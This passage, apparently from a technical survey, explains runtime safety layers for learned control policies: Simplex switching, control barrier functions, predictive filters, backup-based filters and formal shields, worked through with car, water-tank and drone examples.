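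The system's designers had to prevent unnecessary interventions as well as crashes. They ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. For example, the system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and pilots can turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues say this ranking was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot warned during development that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

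To decide when an intervention comes too early, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 accidents in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. Both figures come from organisations that helped to develop the system. Neither shows how well a similar design would protect against a learned policy, which might enter dangerous states far more often than a trained pilot, or in ways the designers did not expect.

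An aircraft may also need several fallback controllers, for example one to avoid the ground and another to stay out of forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first. This makes each part easier to verify, but a manoeuvre to avoid the ground could take the aircraft into forbidden airspace. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but would take more time and money to develop.

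### Control barrier functions

A correcting layer needs a rule that separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Nagumo's theorem suggests using a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and accepting an action on the boundary only if it does not make $h$ decrease. But a rule that applied only on the boundary would not restrict actions until the last possible moment.

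A control barrier function gives a rule that applies throughout the set and becomes stricter near the boundary. At every moment, the action must satisfy

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. A common choice is $\alpha(h)=kh$ for some positive number $k$. The value of $h$ can then fall, but only at a limited rate:

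$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-kt}.$$

The right-hand side never becomes negative, so a machine that starts in the safe set stays there. The function $h$ is a control barrier function only if every state in the set has an available action that satisfies the condition.

The calculation is easiest when the action enters the machine's equations of motion linearly:

$$\dot{s} = f_0(s) + G(s)\,u.$$

Here $f_0$ describes how the state changes when the action is zero, and $G$ describes the effect of the action. By the chain rule, $\dot{h} = \nabla h \cdot f_0 + \nabla h \cdot G\,u$, so the barrier condition is linear in $u$. If $u_{\text{pol}}$ is the policy's proposal and $U$ is the set of actions the machine can perform, the layer solves

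$$\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{pol}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot f_0(s) + \nabla h \cdot G(s)\,u + \alpha(h(s)) \ge 0.$$

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve quickly. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the method with cars in mind. The quadratic program can also include a separate condition that steers the machine towards its goal.

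For the car, the natural choice is $h = d - v^2/2$. The distance changes at a rate of $-v$ and the speed at a rate of $u$, so

$$\dot{h} = -v - vu = -v(1+u).$$

With $\alpha(h)=kh$, the barrier condition becomes

$$u \le \frac{k\,(d - v^2/2)}{v} - 1.$$

At 10 m and 4 m/s, $h$ is 2 and the limit is $k/2 - 1$. If $k$ is 2, the limit is 0, and the quadratic program replaces $+1$ with 0, as in the half-second calculation. If $k$ is 1, the limit is $-0.5$, so the car has to start braking.

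If $k$ is 4, the layer allows the full $+1$. This is safe if the layer checks the condition continuously, because it will reduce the acceleration as the margin shrinks. But if the car held $+1$ for half a second, it would have 2.25 m less space than it needs to stop. The designer has to choose $k$ to suit the time between decisions or test the state at the end of each interval.

The choice of $h$ also matters. If a designer used only the distance, $h=d$, then $\dot{h}$ would be $-v$, which does not depend on the acceleration, so the barrier condition would not constrain the acceleration. Researchers have developed higher-order barrier functions for such cases.

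Another mistake is to choose a safe set that the machine's actuators cannot enforce. Suppose the designer believes the car can brake at 2 m/s² and uses $h = d - v^2/4$. On the boundary, the condition requires $u \le -2$, but the car can only reach $-1$, so the quadratic program has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that can detect conflicts between safety conditions and actuator limits in advance, for machines with linear equations of motion.

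### Does correction give smoother control?

Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a vehicle that started 1.75 m from an obstacle, with a controller that always output full acceleration. The switching layer changed abruptly from full acceleration to full braking, while the barrier function changed the acceleration more gradually and was slightly more conservative.

In the car example, if the layer makes ten decisions a second, a switching monitor accepts the action $+1$ at the 10 m state, but a barrier function with $k=2$ still reduces it to 0. The quadratic program makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition, which can be stricter than the switching test.

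In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) argue that correction may not be smooth, because small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly activate and deactivate a barrier condition, causing chatter. They prefer Simplex partly for this reason.

Both descriptions can be right, depending on $k$. At 4 m/s, a position error of 10 cm changes the car's acceleration limit by 0.05 m/s² if $k$ is 2, but by 0.5 m/s² if $k$ is 20. A switching layer is even more sensitive to such errors, because a tiny error at the threshold can change the action from $+1$ to $-1$. A latch or a minimum period under the fallback controller reduces this problem.

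A third option is to apply a weighted average of the two controllers' actions, with more weight on the fallback controller near the boundary. This avoids sudden switches, but Jäger and colleagues point out that the two actions can cancel each other out. If the policy steers left around a tree and the fallback controller steers right, the average may steer straight at the tree.

### Predictive safety filters

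A barrier function requires a formula for a safe set, which may be hard to find. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *A Predictive Safety Filter for Learning-Based Control of Constrained Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, avoid this by searching for a complete escape plan at every decision. In its basic form, the filter chooses a sequence of $N$ actions that solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{pol}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} s_{i+1} = f(s_i,u_i),\\ s_i \notin \mathcal{F}, \quad u_i \in U,\\ s_N \in \Omega_0. \end{cases}$$

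Here $f$ predicts the next state, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of failure states, and $\Omega_0$ is the resting set. Only the first planned action needs to resemble the policy's proposal. The later ones show that the machine could still reach safety after taking it. The machine carries out the first action, and the filter then makes a new plan.

If the model is accurate and a plan exists now, another will exist at the next decision, because the machine can follow the remaining $N-1$ actions and then stay in $\Omega_0$. If the computer fails to find a new plan in time, the machine can continue with the old one. Wabersich and Zeilinger's full method uses a model built from data and allows for its uncertainty.

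At the 10 m state, a plan of nine half-second steps lets the car coast for one step and brake for eight, so the filter replaces $+1$ with 0. With eight steps, the car must brake from the start to stop in time, so the filter applies $-1$. With seven steps, no plan can stop the car in time, even though the state is safe.

A predictive filter can also compensate for a weak fallback controller. If the fallback brakes at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 16 m to stop from 4 m/s, so a switching monitor that relied on it would classify the 10 m state as unrecoverable. The predictive filter can instead plan to brake at full strength. However, it must optimise an entire plan at every decision, which takes more computing than simulating one fixed manoeuvre.

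### A learned linear safety layer

The previous methods all need a model of how the whole machine moves. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use a neural network that learns only how actions affect a safety signal. The signal $c$ is a measured quantity that must stay at or below a limit $C$, such as a temperature. The network learns from recorded experience to make the prediction

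$$c(s') \approx c(s) + w(s)\cdot a,$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $w(s)$ estimates how strongly each part of the action affects the signal. The layer then finds the closest action to the policy's proposal for which the predicted signal is within the limit. If no more than one limit is in play, the solution is

$$a^* = a - \lambda\,w(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{c(s) + w(s)\cdot a - C}{\|w(s)\|^2}\right\}.$$

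This correction takes very little computation. It is the same kind that a barrier function gives, but it uses data instead of equations of motion to predict the action's effect.

The layer checks only one step ahead, so the signal has to give enough warning. If the signal measured only the car's distance from the wall, the layer would accept $+1$ at the 10 m state, because the car would still be 7.875 m from the wall half a second later. By then, the car could no longer stop before hitting the wall.

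The stopping margin is a better signal. The linear formula predicts no change when the action is zero, so it makes sense here to measure the action from full braking, which leaves the margin unchanged. On this scale, full braking is 0, coasting is 1 and full acceleration is 2. The straight line that best fits the car's true behaviour from the 10 m state predicts that each unit of action uses 2.06 m of margin. With 2 m available, the layer permits 0.97 units, an acceleration of about $-0.03$ m/s², which is close to the exact answer of 0.

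The result depends on how accurate the prediction is. If the network underestimated the effect of the action by 10%, the layer would permit an acceleration of 0.08 m/s² and leave the car about 17 cm short of the space it needed to stop. Such errors are most likely in situations missing from the recorded experience, so the layer shares a weakness of the policy it is supposed to correct.

### When three filters leave the policy alone

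Some filters simulate a fallback controller, so they don't need a formula. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such filters by the states in which each leaves the policy's action unchanged.

**Backup control barrier functions** correct the action. The filter simulates the fallback controller from the current state and applies barrier conditions to points along the simulated path. It leaves the proposed action unchanged if it already satisfies all the conditions. The fallback controller helps define the conditions but never takes control.

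**Model predictive shielding** simulates running the policy until the next decision and a fallback controller after that. It lets the policy keep control if the machine reaches safety in the simulation, and otherwise switches to the fallback controller.

**Gatekeeper** also switches, but it tests many possible switching times. It finds the longest period for which the machine could follow the policy and then still reach safety under the fallback controller. If this period is longer than zero, Gatekeeper lets the policy act.

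At the 10 m state with half-second steps, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper both brake, because accelerating for even one step is unsafe and accelerating for longer is worse. If gatekeeper could test any switching time, it would allow about 0.24 seconds of acceleration, the solution of $8T + T^2 = 2$. A backup barrier function with $k=2$ would make the car coast.

Gatekeeper has an advantage when the fallback manoeuvre is temporarily unavailable. Suppose a car's fallback is to pull onto the hard shoulder, and a parked lorry blocks the shoulder ahead. Pulling over next to the lorry would cause a collision. Model predictive shielding checks only one step ahead, so it would make the car pull over before reaching the lorry, even if the road was clear. Gatekeeper could establish that the car can drive past the lorry and pull over afterwards.

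Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does. This holds because gatekeeper tests many switching times, including the only one that model predictive shielding tests.

They prove a similar result for backup barrier functions, except at the edges of the region where that filter is inactive. This second result assumes that gatekeeper can test arbitrarily short switching times. At the 10 m state, a backup barrier function with $k=5$ would leave $+1$ unchanged, but gatekeeper with half-second steps would reject it. The barrier function would then need much more frequent corrections to keep the car safe.

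The researchers also tested the filters in two simulated tasks, with five random starting positions in each. In the first, a robot had to travel along a narrow corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to hide in a pocket at the side. In the second, a car drove in a clear lane, and its fallback was to change lanes. The table shows how often each filter left the policy in control.

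| Filter | Corridor | Reached the goal | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

In the corridor, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once and then drove to the goal. On the motorway, the first two filters made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear.

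Dimitra Panagou, one of the researchers, also helped develop gatekeeper. Both tasks involve the kind of fallback manoeuvre that gives gatekeeper an advantage, and the percentages would probably be closer with a better fallback controller. The proof that gatekeeper intervenes no more often than model predictive shielding from the same state does not depend on these tasks.

Gatekeeper also needs longer predictions. In the corridor, it could test up to 10 seconds under the policy followed by 12 under the fallback controller, so it might have to predict the motion of the robot and the obstacle 22 seconds ahead. With a shorter limit or only a few switching times to test, it behaves much like model predictive shielding.

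### What engineers have to verify

With all of these designs, engineers can replace or retrain the policy without repeating the safety proof, but they still have to show that the rest of the system works.

| Design | What must be verified | What need not be, besides the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex with a known safe set | The fallback controller keeps the machine in the set, and the monitor detects every action that would leave it | The fallback controller's performance on the task |
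| Control barrier function | Every state in the set has an available action that satisfies the condition, and the equations of motion are accurate | A fallback controller, if the program always has a solution |
| Predictive safety filter | The model is accurate enough, and the machine can stay in the final set | That the computer finds the best plan, as long as the plan is safe |
| Linear safety layer | The learned prediction is accurate for every action the layer may allow, and the signal gives enough warning | A full model of the machine |
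| Backup barrier function | The simulation and its derivatives are accurate, the fallback controller keeps the machine in the final set, and the conditions always have a solution | A formula for the larger safe set |
| Model predictive shielding | The simulation is accurate, and the fallback controller keeps the machine in the final set | That the fallback controller can recover from every state |
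| Gatekeeper | The same, and the simulation correctly predicts the policy's own actions until the switch | That the fallback controller would be safe immediately |

The linear safety layer has the hardest requirement to meet, because it is difficult to prove that a neural network's predictions are accurate everywhere. Without such a proof, the layer may reduce failures but cannot guarantee that none will occur.

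When the monitor relies on simulation, the fallback controller can be unverified. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the controller only has to propose escape routes, and that the monitor checks each one before relying on it. If the controller fails to find a new route, the machine follows the last one that passed. A neural network could therefore generate the routes, provided engineers have verified the monitor, its model and the final safe set.

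Sha lists three requirements for the software around the controllers: faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one, the simple one must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every type of fault the designers have considered. For example, even a correct braking routine is useless if a crash in the policy's software prevents it from running.

Correcting the action also depends on the program that solves the optimisation problem. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) point out that it can be difficult to certify such a program for every possible flight situation, as engineers would have to do before using it in an aircraft's control loop. They derive formulas that give the corrected action directly for any number of barrier conditions, as long as the same conditions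 remain active. When the active conditions change, their method still has to run the optimisation program.

Switching usually requires less computing while the machine is running than correcting the action does. In their 2026 paper, Jäger and colleagues report that the decision module on their robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, less than a tenth of the time between decisions. It was this fast because they had calculated in advance the regions from which the fallback controllers could recover.

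## Shields computed from a model and a formal rule

The designer of a shield writes the safety rule in logic, so the rule can require events to happen in a certain order or a valve to stay open for a minimum time, as well as forbid certain states. A program computes the shield before the machine starts, so at run time the monitor only looks up which actions the rule allows.

### From a written rule to a list of allowed actions

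*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out and, if the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. Within these limits, the agent has to learn which water levels save the most heating energy.

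The rule is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". With one step per second, the rule for closing the valve is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed})\big).$$

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. A matching formula covers opening, and $\mathbf{G}(\text{level}>0) \wedge \mathbf{G}(\text{level}<100)$ covers the water level. The program then builds the shield as follows:

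1. It translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine whose state records whatever the rule depends on. Here six states record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been so for one, two, or at least three seconds.
2. It takes a model of the tank with 100 states, one for each litre.
3. It pairs every state of the automaton with every water level. The 600 pairs, one state for a broken rule and one for behaviour that the model excludes make 602 states.
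4. It solves a safety game on these states, using the fixed-point algorithm that marks every state from which the worst possible flows could force a violation.
5. For each unmarked state, it lists the actions that lead only to unmarked states, whatever the flows turn out to be.

If the tank holds between 3 and 4 litres and the valve has been open for a while, the shield forbids closing it. The valve would have to stay closed for three seconds, in which 3 litres could flow out, and the model treats a level below 1 litre as empty. The shield also forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in before it may close again. The designer didn't write down these thresholds, which follow from the rule and the model.

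Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule holds as long as the real tank behaves as the model allows, so the guarantee lapses if the tank springs a leak that the model excludes. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then produce a violation whatever the agent did next.

The model can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. In a maze where the agent collects coins, a full model must record which coins remain, so 40 coins multiply the number of states by about a trillion. The shield only needs the positions of the agent and its opponents. The experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* used such reduced models, which were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can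 handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

### Offering allowed actions or overwriting forbidden ones

A designer can place the shield before or after the policy. In pre-shielding, the policy receives the list of allowed actions and chooses from it. In post-shielding, the policy chooses freely, and the shield replaces a forbidden choice with an allowed one.

Pre-shielding lets the policy, which has learned what earns reward, choose among the safe actions. It is simple to set up when the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms do, but can be difficult with other algorithms.

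Post-shielding works with almost any policy, including one that has finished training and does not account for the shield. But the replacement action may be a poor choice for the task. If the rule forbids a drone to fly north, the shield might send it south when east would have been nearly as good as north. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy should rank its actions so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. Replacing actions can also interfere with training, because the policy receives the reward for an action it did not choose.

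### A drone that tries to collide

An absolute shield treats the environment as an adversary and allows an action only if no sequence of events in the model could then force a failure. The overview article tests this on the grid where a second drone tries to ram the learner. With a pre-shield, the learner had no collisions in five training runs. It also learned to deliver in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, because the shield handled dodging, which was the hard part of the task. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward.

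In the model, the second drone can make any move, so the guarantee also holds if that drone flies carelessly or at random. But requiring safety in the worst case can be too strict, as with the car whose brakes might fail in any second.

### A limit on the probability of failure

A probabilistic shield uses the transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ and tolerates a small risk $\varepsilon$. Let $m_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching a failure state within $h$ steps of state $s$, if the agent acts as safely as possible. It is 1 in every failure state. In all other states, $m_0(s)=0$ and

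$$m_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, m_{h-1}(s').$$

The shield allows action $a$ if the sum for that action is at most $\varepsilon$. This test assumes the agent takes $a$ now and then acts safely for the remaining steps. Computing time grows in proportion to the numbers of states, actions and steps.

Suppose a drone is beside a building. Flying east would hit the wall, and flying north carries a 5% risk that the wind will push it into the wall, so its lowest one-step risk is 0.05. Now suppose the drone starts one cell further west. If it flies east, it reaches the cell beside the building 95% of the time and otherwise drifts to a cell with no immediate danger. The two-step risk of flying east is therefore $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$, so a shield that looks two steps ahead allows the move if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 but blocks it if $\varepsilon$ is 0.03.

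The number of steps $h$ must be finite because even a tiny unavoidable risk at every step makes failure almost certain in the long run. A designer can set $h$ to the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

In the overview article's demonstration with wind, the shields looked 20 steps ahead, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower values of $\varepsilon$ led to fewer crashes during training. With $\varepsilon=0$, the drone flew all the way around the buildings and ended with a lower reward. With 0.03 or 0.05, it took a much shorter route between them, but the shield kept it off the narrowest route and it stayed slightly further from the walls than the unshielded agent did. These two agents learned faster and earned more reward than either the unshielded agent or the agent with $\varepsilon=0$.

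A fixed $\varepsilon$ can leave the drone with no allowed action, for example after a gust has blown it into a dangerous cell. The designer then needs a fallback, such as landing or taking the least risky action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* avoids this problem by comparing each action with the safest one available. Its shield allows an action if $\delta$ times the action's risk is no greater than the lowest risk in that state. With $\delta=0.5$ and a lowest risk of 2%, it allows risks up to 4%. The safest action always passes, but if that action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any.

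### How safe steps add up to a broken limit

A probabilistic shield can approve every step and still let the agent exceed the overall limit. Suppose an agent has four decisions to make, and each time it can choose a risk-free action or one that causes a failure 6% of the time. The designer wants the total probability of failure to be at most 10%. Using the risky action once is within the limit. Using it twice gives

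$$1 - 0.94^2 \approx 11.6\%,$$

and using it all four times gives $1-0.94^4 \approx 21.9\%$.

The shield in the demonstrations would allow all four uses. Before each one, it calculates the risk of using the action now and acting safely afterwards, which is always 6%. It does not count the risks the agent has already survived. The overview article discusses a thought experiment of this kind and compares three possible rules.

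| When the shield allows the risky action | Highest total risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever playing safe afterwards would meet the limit | 21.9% | The agent can exceed the overall limit |
| Only if the agent has not used it before | 6% | The shield must keep track of past risks and is hard to compute |
| Never | 0% | In other models, the agent may have no allowed action even though a safe policy exists |

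The article argues for allowing the action whenever safe play would still meet the limit, because a shield that counts past risks restricts an agent for dangers that never materialised. This is reasonable if $\varepsilon$ is meant as a tolerance for each decision, since a drone that has survived three gusts is in no more danger from the fourth. But if the designer has promised a regulator that at most 10% of missions will fail, about 219 failures in 1,000 missions would break the promise. Dividing the limit equally among the four decisions doesn't help much, because it leaves 2.5% for each, which rules out the risky action altogether.

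### Carrying a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, enforce the overall limit by adding the agent's remaining risk budget $q$ to the state. When the agent takes an action, it also assigns a budget $\alpha(s')$ to each state that might follow. The shield requires

$$\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha(s') \ge m(s'),$$

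where $m(s')$ is the lowest probability of ever reaching a failure state from $s'$. A failure state always uses a budget of 1.

In the four-decision example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.10. If it takes the risky action, its budget $q'$ after surviving must satisfy

$$0.06 \times 1 + 0.94\,q' \le 0.10,$$

so $q'$ is at most about 0.043. That is too little for a second use, but the shield also accepts random choices. The agent may take the risky action again with a probability of 71%, which brings the total risk to exactly 10%. This is less restrictive than allowing one use, and it still meets the limit.

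The agent can also divide its budget unevenly. Suppose a drone has a budget of 4%, and the wind is equally likely to blow it into a wide street or a narrow one. If only the narrow street has a useful shortcut, the agent can assign 8% to the narrow street and nothing to the wide one.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent that follows these conditions stays within the limit during and after training. If some policy has a total risk strictly below the limit, the best reward under the shield approaches the best that any policy could earn within the limit as the calculated minimum risks approach their exact values. In their experiments, with limits between 0.1% and 5%, the shielded agents met the limit throughout training. The shield makes the learning problem larger, and the shielded agents usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded ones. They learned much more slowly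 in two tasks where the agent had to find a long way around a pool of lava.

All of this assumes that the designer knows the probabilities. An action that fails 6% of the time has about a 54% chance of causing no failures in ten trials, and a shield that relied on those trials would then treat it as risk-free. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimated probability with a confidence interval and assume the worst values within it. If an action caused 6 failures in 100 trials, a standard 95% interval runs from about 2.2% to 12.6%. With a limit of 10%, the shield would not let the agent take that action with certainty even once. After 600 failures in 10,000 trials, the upper end would be about 6.5%, and the shield would allow it. (In a full model each interval has to be wider, so that all of them are likely to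 be right at once.)

In the experiments, shields built from plain estimates often broke the limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met the limit, but reward was lower until more data narrowed the intervals. With too little data, the program sometimes could not build a robust shield.

### Why a shield cannot allow every safe policy

An absolute shield can allow every policy that never breaks the rule and still stop every other policy from breaking it. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the equivalent is impossible in general when the probability of breaking the rule must stay within a limit strictly between 0 and 1. A shield cannot always allow every policy that stays within such a limit and still keep every other policy within it.

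In their example, wind blows a drone to the left or right with equal probability. Each side has a shortcut that causes a crash 20% of the time, and the limit on total crash risk is 10%. A policy that takes only the left shortcut or only the right one has a total risk of 10%, which is acceptable. A policy that takes whichever shortcut it meets has a total risk of 20%.

Suppose the wind has blown the drone to the left and the policy proposes the shortcut there. The shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. If it blocks the left shortcut, it interferes with the acceptable policy that uses only that shortcut. If it allows the left shortcut, it must block the right one on other flights, which interferes with the acceptable policy that uses only the right one.

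Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have made the safest choices on the other side, so it allows every safe policy but can also allow unsafe ones. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous choices there. It guarantees the limit, but in the experiments it allowed no more than an absolute shield. A saturated shield may, for example, allow the left shortcut and always block the right one, and adding any other permission would break the limit.

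To get close to a saturated shield, the researchers start with an absolute one and add permissions from flight records, checking the total risk each time. They can do this from existing logs or after each new flight. Adding permissions during a flight would be unsafe, because the shield would allow the left shortcut on flights to the left and the right shortcut on flights to the right, bringing the total risk back to 20%.

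They tested the shields on a drone delivery task. The agent was trained only for reward and failed 24.0% of the time without a shield. The table shows the agent's probability of failure with each shield and the share of its choices that the shield allowed.

| Shield | Failures, limit 5% | Choices allowed | Failures, limit 20% | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
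| Fixed extra risk allowed at each step | 0.1% | 21.1% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Permissions added after each flight | 4.9% | 25.4% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Permissions added from logs | 5.0% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The shield with a fixed allowance at each step was either nearly as strict as the absolute one or had no effect. The shields built from flight records used much more of the permitted risk without exceeding it. But they depend on the agent repeating its behaviour. With an agent that chose its actions at random, they allowed almost exactly the same share of choices as the absolute shield did.

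### Rules that something good must happen

A drone can avoid hitting buildings by hovering over its depot forever. To rule out this behaviour, the designer might add a rule that the drone must eventually reach its customer. This rule is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen at some point. The rules discussed so far are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens.

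Liveness is harder to enforce than safety because no finite record can prove a violation. A collision breaks a safety rule at a definite moment, and the shield can work backwards from there to find the last chance to prevent it. But a drone that has circled for an hour could still deliver its package in the next minute. If the shield takes over then, it may interfere with a policy that was about to succeed, and if it keeps waiting, the drone may never arrive.

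A shield can at least keep the drone out of states from which success is impossible, for example by stopping it from draining its battery too far from the customer. The shield in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also blocks actions that could trap the agent in a loop that never reaches one of its goals. This is enough to ensure that the agent reaches its goals if it keeps exploring and so eventually tries every allowed action. A deployed policy that has stopped exploring may still repeat a loop forever, even though it could leave at any time.

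The shield then has to push the agent towards the goal. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) does this for policies that choose actions at random with learned probabilities. The shield raises the probability of actions that make progress, by an amount that an operator can change while the machine is running. If the shield gives such an action at least a 5% chance at every decision, the chance that the agent still hasn't taken it after 100 decisions is about 0.6%. The operator might use a low setting in normal operation and a high one when the battery is running out. Anand and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a low enough setting keeps the reward as close as desired to the unshielded optimum, although the agent then takes longer to reach the goal.

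### Deadlines, speed and jerk

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, the rule "the drone must reach its charger within a minute" is broken if the minute ends before the drone arrives, so a safety layer can compute when the drone has to leave.

Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce such deadlines during training, even when the target is moving unpredictably. They use control barrier functions instead of a finite model. If $\tau$ is the time left, $D$ the present distance to the target, and $v_{\text{target}}$, $v_{\text{agent}}$ and $v_{\text{wind}}$ the greatest possible speeds, the spare time is

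$$\tau - \frac{D + v_{\text{target}}\,\tau}{v_{\text{agent}} - v_{\text{wind}}}.$$

Suppose a drone that can fly at 15 m/s must reach a charging lorry within 60 seconds. The lorry is 300 m away and can drive at 4 m/s, and the wind can slow the drone by 3 m/s. In the worst case, the lorry drives directly away for the full 60 seconds and the drone has to cover 540 m at 12 m/s. That takes 45 seconds, which leaves 15 seconds for exploring. As this spare time runs out, the layer corrects the agent's actions as little as possible while keeping the spare time from falling below zero. For several targets, the method adds up the worst-case journeys between them. Yüksel and colleagues tested it in simulation, with a model in which the agent can change direction instantly.

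Other rules limit how fast something changes. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, study limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which can injure passengers even when a car hits nothing. Their model records only the car's position, so the shield calculates these quantities from successive positions. With one-second steps, the acceleration is

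$$s_t - 2s_{t-1} + s_{t-2}.$$

Suppose a car can change its speed by at most 1 m/s each second and is now 2 m from a wall. If it was 3 m away a second ago, it can stop in time. If it was 5 m away, it is travelling at 3 m/s and will cover at least another 2 m and then 1 m before it stops, so it will hit the wall. The shield can't distinguish these cases using only the present position.

Speed depends on two successive positions, acceleration on three and jerk on four. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield for jerk only ever needs to store the last three positions, because the candidate next position supplies the fourth, and that fewer are not enough in general. On a road with 100 positions, storing three instead of four cuts the number of possible histories from 100 million to a million. They reduce the work further by applying the speed limit first, then the acceleration limit and then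 the jerk limit, so the program never examines the accelerations in a sequence that already breaks the speed limit.

A shield is also less likely to exist for a richer rule. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) deals with rules about numbers and other data, and says that the environment can usually force a violation whatever the agent does. The designer then has to find which part of the rule can't be guaranteed, and either relax it or justify a stronger assumption about the environment.

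## Training the policy with the safety layer in place

A policy trained without a safety layer does not learn how the layer will change its actions. The designer can instead switch the layer on before training starts, so that the agent learns in the filtered environment, where every action passes through the layer before it takes effect. This can prevent accidents during training, and in theory it does not reduce long-run reward. But the policy may be unsafe without the layer, and if the layer makes mistakes, training can teach the policy to exploit them.

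### The filtered-environment theorem

Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the layer sends to the machine when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$. The filtered environment has the reward $r(s,\phi(s,a))$ and the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a))$. Oh and colleagues make these assumptions about it:

- The filter is perfect. It always outputs an action that keeps the system in the viability kernel $\Omega^*$, and it leaves every such action unchanged.
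- The filter, the environment and the reward function stay the same over time, and rewards are bounded.
- Every training episode starts in $\Omega^*$.

They then prove three claims:

1. The system stays in $\Omega^*$ throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that provably converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges in the filtered environment, as long as its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, hold there.
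3. If a policy's return in the filtered environment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then the same policy, deployed with the same filter, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any safe policy could achieve.

The first claim follows directly from the assumptions. The second holds because the filtered environment is itself an ordinary Markov decision process. For the third, write $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for the actions that keep the system in $\Omega^*$. The best achievable value $V$ in the filtered environment satisfies

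$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A}\Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\} = \max_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\}.$$

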